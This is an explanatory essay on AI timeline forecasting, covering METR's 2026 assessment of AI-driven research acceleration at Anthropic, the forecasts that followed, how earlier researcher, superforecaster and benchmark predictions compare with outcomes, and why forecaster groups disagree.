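The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic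 does.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic had not reached the SAR stage, and METR did not claim that it had.

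Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. METR had the right to say it had seen such evidence, and it listed the kinds, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. It also acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

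The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the result significant partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders must rely on METR for that finding, as they must for the 80% attributed to AI. The benchmark scores give some public support for the acceleration itself, although they come from a period when Anthropic's benchmarks were getting too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones.

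The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them because the alternative was no report. He supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the missing information. He also explained why outsiders had disagreed about the pace. If they looked only at Anthropic's public models, the trend in scores could look unchanged except for one sudden jump when it released Mythos. Including the unreleased models made a general acceleration much more plausible.

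METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before, which makes it more credible that METR didn't simply accept the company's account. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its framing and small sample, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

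### Why a doubling of progress implies a larger change in research

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

An AI's capabilities depend on both computing power and the efficiency of the software. Suppose each used to account for half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software used to account for two-thirds of progress, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

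Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so thinking faster helps them only up to a point. In the simple formula Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she got a range of about four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate to about ten times.

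An uplift of ten would mean that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing for every day that passes. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. Their report supports the estimate of ten less than it seems to, because METR had a low opinion of an earlier survey of the same company's staff. The estimate also depends on METR's central figure being right and on AI having caused most of the acceleration.

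Cotra argued that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic itself had written in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

### The November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their equivalent of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

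In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder had been January 2030, so he had presumably expected SAR even later. In under three months, Lifland moved his SAR estimate at least two years earlier.

The forecasters called METR's report the biggest reason. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. (If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They also calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the pace in "AI 2027".

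They then forecast SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

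The last method is to run the August model many times and keep only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. These runs are a small and unusual minority, and if the model missed the acceleration because of a structural mistake, they contain that mistake too. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. They discussed what might have been wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had written the post quickly and it might contain errors.

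The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than five separate results would be, because nearly all of them start from Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it. An error in either would affect most of the table. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low figure that METR said would not surprise it, and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so anyone who shared his view would have had little reason to change their dates.

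Kokotajlo was less certain than the post's title, which predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Later that month, he said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, but might take until 2028 or 2029.

### Christiano, Erdil and other responses

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) records one of the most widely discussed forecasts of the month. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything, a more advanced stage than SAR or AGI. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year at closer to 10% than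 1%.

Others also shortened their timelines. Patel, who had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that "monumentally transformative things" might happen within months rather than years. He was partly responding to Christiano. Both Christiano and the AI Futures Project gave their forecasts after METR's report, and Cotra had discussed her article with Kokotajlo and Lifland before publishing it. The November forecasts are therefore largely several people's interpretations of the same evidence.

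Some people who took METR's findings seriously still thought others were overreacting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had been publicly describing the acceleration.

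Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most substantial sceptical answer in a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The two agreed on more than Patel had expected and disagreed mainly about what happens after AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would then keep improving itself rapidly within the next three years, even without more computing power or new data from the world. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance because he didn't think the evidence supported more.

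METR's estimate bears on only part of this disagreement. It suggests that AI was already speeding up research at a company whose computing power was still growing, but not that progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped. In Cotra's formula, if labour and experiments count equally, making researchers ten times faster only roughly triples the pace of software progress. New ideas also get harder to find. To sustain the acceleration, AI would have to improve quickly enough to overcome both effects. Kokotajlo answered that AI's present weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, would largely disappear once AI was doing the research.

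By late 2026, even Erdil, a sceptic, had a median of 2040 for the full automation of work. In his 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra, his median for transformative AI had been 2073. The two targets differ, so the 33-year gap is not an exact measure of how far his views had moved.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also answered a reader who doubted his account because he used AI in his job every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that existing models could not do all white-collar work, and called it naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 could. This is consistent with his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, which depends on AI first speeding up the work of AI researchers. Most office workers would see little of that stage, especially if the companies kept their best models to themselves.

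## How the forecasts compare with what happened

AGI has not arrived by the definitions most forecasters used, so nobody can score their AGI dates yet. But AI researchers, superforecasters and the AI Futures Project also made smaller forecasts, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, and many of those can now be checked.

### Tasks from the researcher surveys

In Grace's surveys, a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues asked about the first six tasks in this table in 2016 and added the last two in 2023. Each forecast is the year when the respondents' combined probability curve reached 50%.

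| Task | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still much slower at the end of 2024 | At least 2 years late |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No known success | About 2 years late so far |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did it in 2021 | 3 years early |
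| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at high school | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 did it in 2022–2023 | 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 did it in 2025 | 25 years early |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Coding agents could do it by about 2025 | Up to 3 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 | 24 years early |

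The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. By 2023, researchers had already brought their forecast for AI success on it forward to 2033 or earlier, but success came sooner than they expected. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, and the best human score that year was 90.

In 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, and the forecast dates for all 20 have now passed. Most of these tasks involve language, images or code, where AI has generally done well. Only two, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, are physical, and robots could do neither by the forecast date.

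The definition of "feasible" makes some tasks hard to score, because a lab may be able to do something it has never tried. Respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2019, but the annual contest attracted mostly university teams, not the richest labs. They also expected AI to beat the best StarCraft II players by 2022, which is hard to score for a different reason. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but the question required AI to beat the best players using only a video of the screen, and AlphaStar got its information from the game more directly.

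In early 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023). He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, when the surveyed researchers had expected about 9. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Levermore had no part in the survey, although AI Impacts, which ran it, published his analysis.

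Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability for each task and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 after he changed his verdict on two tasks. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

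Levermore called this "a fairly good job", and the researchers did predict the overall pace fairly well. But they showed little ability to tell which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, enough to expect nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method somewhat understates the researchers' skill, because he usually rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

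Forecasts for many tasks moved in the wrong direction in the later surveys. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the rounds and found that researchers predicted later dates for 15 of them in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents given the fixed-probability form of the question then predicted that AI would write a bestselling novel about six years earlier than the previous survey had. Their date for AI proving theorems worth publishing in a top journal did not change.

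### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on research mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2050 an AI given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, would solve one "without more input from humans". In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI's solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come.

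An AI-assisted proof may not meet the condition about human input, but the forecast still looks wrong because by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

Several groups answered similar questions later, when they had more evidence:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 50% by 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
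| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | By mid-2026 | 50% by December 2035 |

The December 2024 figure comes from the fourth round of Grace's survey, which AI Impacts has released. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Researchers expected a famous problem to be solved slightly later than they had a year earlier.

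The LEAP experts' question also counted AI that "substantially" helped people solve a Millennium problem, so their date should have been earlier than the researchers'. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median was 60%, but the experts disagreed widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter terms, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Only 17 people had made a forecast, and together they gave a 26.5% chance that AI would meet these terms before 2030.

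Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, forecast a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by December 2027. He now calls that "woefully off". He had expected AI to do well on hard problems with known answers, but thought new insights might be much harder for it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

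### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and shorter-term events in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Three years later, the institute scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The two groups were about equally accurate, but only a few of the questions were about AI.

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also assigned probabilities to ranges of scores on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave the correct ranges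 probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%.

The institute scored its own tournament, and Tetlock, its chief scientist, made superforecasters famous. It had reason to want them to do well, so its finding that they did badly on AI is easier to believe. But a handful of questions about the same few years is not much evidence, because one unexpectedly good generation of models could have made all these forecasts wrong at once.

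### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The forecasters who did best on benchmarks already expected very fast progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year, and 421 of them replied. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI published the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

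| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
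| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is from OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers added o3's results to the form several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents may have used the older figures. Respondents who knew about o3 had a large advantage in forecasting FrontierMath scores.

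Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they had underestimated how much a model could help a beginner.

Two of the three organisations behind the results have promoted the idea that AI will soon automate AI research. This matters little for the benchmark scores, because the organisers took them from published results. The organisers also reported overestimates by their own readers. Respondents expected far more public concern about AI than there was, and they overestimated progress on software repairs.

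### The authors of "AI 2027" grade their scenario

*AI 2027* included dated numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared these predictions with events and calculated a pace of progress for each. If the scenario has AI reaching a certain score after six months and AI takes nine, the pace is about 67%. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in July they revised this to about 75%.

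AI again improved at fixing software more slowly than forecast. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its valuation was below it. When the authors wrote the scenario, they also overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers, so the later figures for this fell short of the forecast too.

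The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends heavily on which version counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 104% of the pace the authors say their model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the chart they published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and their method left room for judgement. The 65% figure averages categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They chose the figure that made their scenario look worse, so they don't seem to have flattered themselves.

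The scenario starts in April 2025, and AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the events of the 21 months to January 2027 would take 32 months, and those of the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take 51, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. At 75%, it would arrive around the end of 2028. The authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay these dates further unless AI sped up the research.

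METR's estimate from Anthropic later suggested that it had, and Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how far AI had come and the second how fast it was advancing.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared how several groups' forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it a little. He wrote that when a leader said something would happen within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

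Todd expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, but he still underestimated it in two of the five forecasts he made there. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The other three results fell within his ranges or are likely to. For instance, he expected METR's time horizon to reach six hours by the end of 2026, while most panelists expected three, which AI reached in April.

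Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that a score of 10% will rise to about 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, however, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

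Todd has a stake in the finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI, because it supports his side of a dispute. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he publishes the forecasts he got wrong, and the benchmark scores don't depend on his opinion. His verdict on company leaders is less secure because it depends on which of their many statements he counts.

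AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favourable to famous forecasters. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September it had settled five of its 11. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

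The site is anonymous and picks bold claims, which are more likely to fail. Amodei's forecast also shows that a prediction can miss by only months. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September, a year after that period ended. This fits the slow end of Todd's rule, but only for one company. Hinton's 2016 forecast doesn't fit the rule at all, because hospitals still employ radiologists.

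### Do early milestones mean that AGI will come early?

Researchers are not wrong by the same proportion on every forecast, so their error on one milestone can't simply be applied to AGI. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, and it needed about three, or a ninth of the time. If their 24-year forecast for HLMI had been wrong by the same proportion, machines would have outperformed people at every task in less than three years, by mid-2026. That had not happened by then.

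Long-range forecasts that were too late can also be recognized sooner than those that were too early. If AI does something in 2026 that people expected in 2050, the forecast was clearly too late, but nobody can know yet whether another task expected in 2050 will take until 2090. So any long-range forecast settled so far must have been too late, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

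The 2016 survey allows a fairer check because its full list of tasks is available. Respondents put only three of the 32 tasks more than 20 years away: the Putnam, publishable theorems and a bestselling novel. AI has done the first and come close to the second, which required it to routinely think of the theorems as well as prove them. One or two successes out of three within ten years is far more than the respondents expected, but both tasks are in mathematics, so the two results are not fully independent.

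The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem slightly after reaching HLMI, as if solving one required nearly everything people can do. AI has since solved one without being HLMI, so they misjudged how hard such problems are compared with other work. Their error may mean that AI is closer to HLMI than they thought, or that mathematics needs less general ability than they thought, as turned out to be true of chess.

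A test by Epoch AI supports the second explanation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its researchers gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard on any task that Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

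GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two best-known models in the test, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a difference that forecasts based on benchmarks would have missed. Claude Fable 5.2 was not very far below the standard, and because Epoch AI's employees are specialists, a model that falls short of them might still outperform a typical office worker.

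In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the benchmark results didn't show which group was right about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagreed about AGI mainly because Erdil thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to it than Lifland did, not because he expected lower scores.

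Revenue is the best reason not to dismiss the benchmarks, because customers pay for work they find useful. By the end of 2025, three companies had about twice the revenue that the AI Digest respondents had expected, even though those respondents were among the most optimistic forecasters. But a company can earn a lot from a tool that still needs supervision, so high revenue doesn't show that AI can replace the people who use it.

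People who expected AGI late because they thought AI would struggle with mathematics or programming now have reason to expect it earlier. Progress in those fields should matter much less to people who thought the obstacles were robotics or office work that nobody can check automatically. The missed forecasts for laundry and LEGO are a reason to be cautious about moving forecasts earlier for definitions that include physical work, such as HLMI.

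### Forecasts that nobody can judge yet

Nearly every AGI forecast made since the 1990s is still unresolved. The most extreme will be resolved first. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived, as the AI Futures Project expects, and whether superintelligence arrived within a year, to which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance. Legg's date for minimal AGI is 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so their forecasts run until 2030.

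The AI safety researchers' median of 2033 comes next, and Muehlhauser's range begins in 2034. The most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave 2050, and Grace's respondents in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also lists the 2022 tournament's dates for advanced AI, which were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The superforecasters have done worse than the experts on AI so far, which is a reason to give their later date less weight. But only nine of those experts specialised in AI, and the settled questions cover only the first three years of a forecast that runs for decades.

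Some early dates have already passed, but the outcomes don't show whether the forecasts were right. In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, which was the outcome they considered 90% likely. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that won't show Christiano's forecast was wrong either, because he thought superintelligence probably wouldn't arrive by then.

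## Why the groups disagree

Until more of these dates pass, we can mostly only compare the forecasts with each other. The table lists the main forecasts. Its last column is the 50% year minus the year of the poll, so it can differ slightly from the number of years the pollsters published.

| Asked | Group | People | What had to arrive | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists | 67 | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
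| 2006 | Audience at AI@50 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| 2009 | AGI researchers | 21 | Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 36 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence conference | 35 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | AGI researchers | 72 | Most professions | 2040 | 27 |
| 2012–13 | Most-cited AI scientists | 29 | Most professions | 2050 | 37 |
| 2013 | LessWrong readers | 1,636 | The Singularity | 2090 | 77 |
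| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 524 | Over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Up to 89 | Advanced AI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 774 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 93 |
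| February 2026 | Metaculus users | Nearly 2,000 responses | Four tests, including robotics | 2033 | 7 |
| February 2026 | AI safety researchers | 59 | Over 90% of job roles | 2033 | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | 339 in 2025 | 90th-percentile desk work | About 2057 | 31 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | 6 | Top-expert mental work | Around the end of 2027 | About 1 |

Seven of the eleven forecasts from before 2023 put human-level AI 36 to 45 years away. That distance hardly shrank over the years, so the predicted date moved from 2045 in the 2009 poll to 2060 in 2022, though by then pollsters were also surveying ordinary researchers instead of AGI enthusiasts. None of the six forecasts from 2023 onward falls in the 36-to-45-year range.

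AI researchers shortened their estimates between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Metaculus users had started shortening theirs earlier, from a median of 50 years in 2020. But in the year before February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they pushed both their 25% and 50% dates back by two years.

The gap between AI scientists and the people most concerned with AGI seems to have grown. In 2012–13 the most-cited scientists expected to wait 37 years, while AGI researchers expected to wait 27. In 2026 LEAP's experts expected to wait more than four times as long as AI safety researchers. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, and the table has no 2026 date from AI scientists in general.

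The Friendly AI community's forecasts changed the most. In 2013, LessWrong readers' date for the Singularity was 40 years later than the most-cited scientists' date for human-level AI. The Singularity is a more extreme event than human-level AI, but Carl Shulman also gave a late date for human-level AI itself that year, 2083. By 2026, the community's successors were giving some of the earliest dates. The AGI community's forecasts are harder to track because the table has no separate date for that group after 2013.

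### Who joins and who answers

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers on it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and one in ten of them goes to work on AI safety, compared with one in a hundred of the other 800. The safety group then has 28 members, and 20 of them (71%) expect AGI within ten years. Among the other 972 researchers, the share is 19%. The typical members of the two groups now disagree, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

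If this kind of selection occurs, the most committed people should give the earliest dates, and members of a community should largely agree. Several findings fit this pattern. LessWrong readers with closer ties to the forum gave earlier dates in 2011. In AI Impacts' corrected database, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The middle half of the safety researchers' answers in 2026 spanned only five years. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, and Metaculus users gave the same median year as the safety researchers.

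Doubters may also decline to answer, as Hubert Dreyfus did. That would make nearly every date in the table too early, but it would explain a difference between two groups only if doubters were more likely to refuse in one group than in the other.

Selection explains other cases less well. Effective altruists made up twice their expected share of LEAP's respondents, but correcting for this hardly changed the forecasts. Shulman was involved with the Singularity Institute despite his late date. Selection also can't explain why one person's forecast changes. Geoffrey Hinton shortened his from 30–50 years to 5–20, and Eli Lifland brought his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) forward by at least two years in under three months, both without having to join a new community.

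### Definitions and wording

If the groups disagree only because they define human-level AI differently, harder targets should get later dates, and most of the disagreement should disappear when everyone gets the same definition. Within a single group, harder targets often do get later dates. The people Ross Gruetzemacher surveyed in 2018 expected AI that could do 99% of paid tasks to arrive 25 years after AI that could do 90%. But machine-learning researchers gave nearly the same date in 2019 as in 2016 and 2022, although the 2019 target was clearly easier.

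Müller and Bostrom gave every group the same definition, and the groups' dates still differed by ten years, though that may have been due to chance. In 2026 the definitions differed, but this doesn't obviously explain why the safety researchers' date was 24 years earlier than LEAP's. Their target included physical jobs and a cost below human wages, which should have made their date later. LEAP's target was harder in other respects, since it covered every kind of desk work and required a product on sale. To explain the gap, those requirements would have to add more than 24 years, because they would also have to offset the lack of physical work.

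A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others, as 80,000 Hours argues about the Metaculus question. The question requires general robotic abilities, which AI could take years to develop after it can do most remote jobs. But it doesn't require AI to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific insights, so a system might meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

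The evidence on the effect of wording is better, because Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms of their question at random. The dates from the two forms were 17 years apart in 2023, a larger gap than the one between AGI researchers and the most-cited scientists a decade earlier.

The wording of the question also affects whether the gap appears to have grown. The safety researchers named the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. The AI researchers who answered that kind of question in 2023 gave a median of 20 years, or 2043, which is ten years later than the safety researchers' 2033. Müller and Bostrom also found a ten-year gap with the same kind of question. The published date of 2047 makes the gap look larger because it combines answers to both forms of the question.

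So if the 2023 respondents represent AI scientists, the gap has not grown in calendar years, and it may have shrunk, since those researchers have had three more years to change their minds. The gap has more than doubled if LEAP's experts represent informed opinion, but about seven years of LEAP's date come from counting the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century.

### What people at the companies see

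The groups disagree most about when AI will be able to do AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

The groups may disagree because they have different information. People at the leading companies use models months before anyone else. If this explains the disagreement, they should expect AGI sooner and be right more often, and outsiders should move towards their view when the evidence becomes public. The events of November 2026 partly fit this explanation. The AI Futures Project moved its dates after METR had seen Anthropic's internal data. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, company leaders had slightly overestimated recent progress, while superforecasters and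 the public had greatly underestimated it. But the need to raise money could also lead company leaders to predict AGI sooner. LEAP's industry experts gave much the same answers as its other experts, though this is weak evidence against the explanation because few of the industry experts worked at the leading companies.

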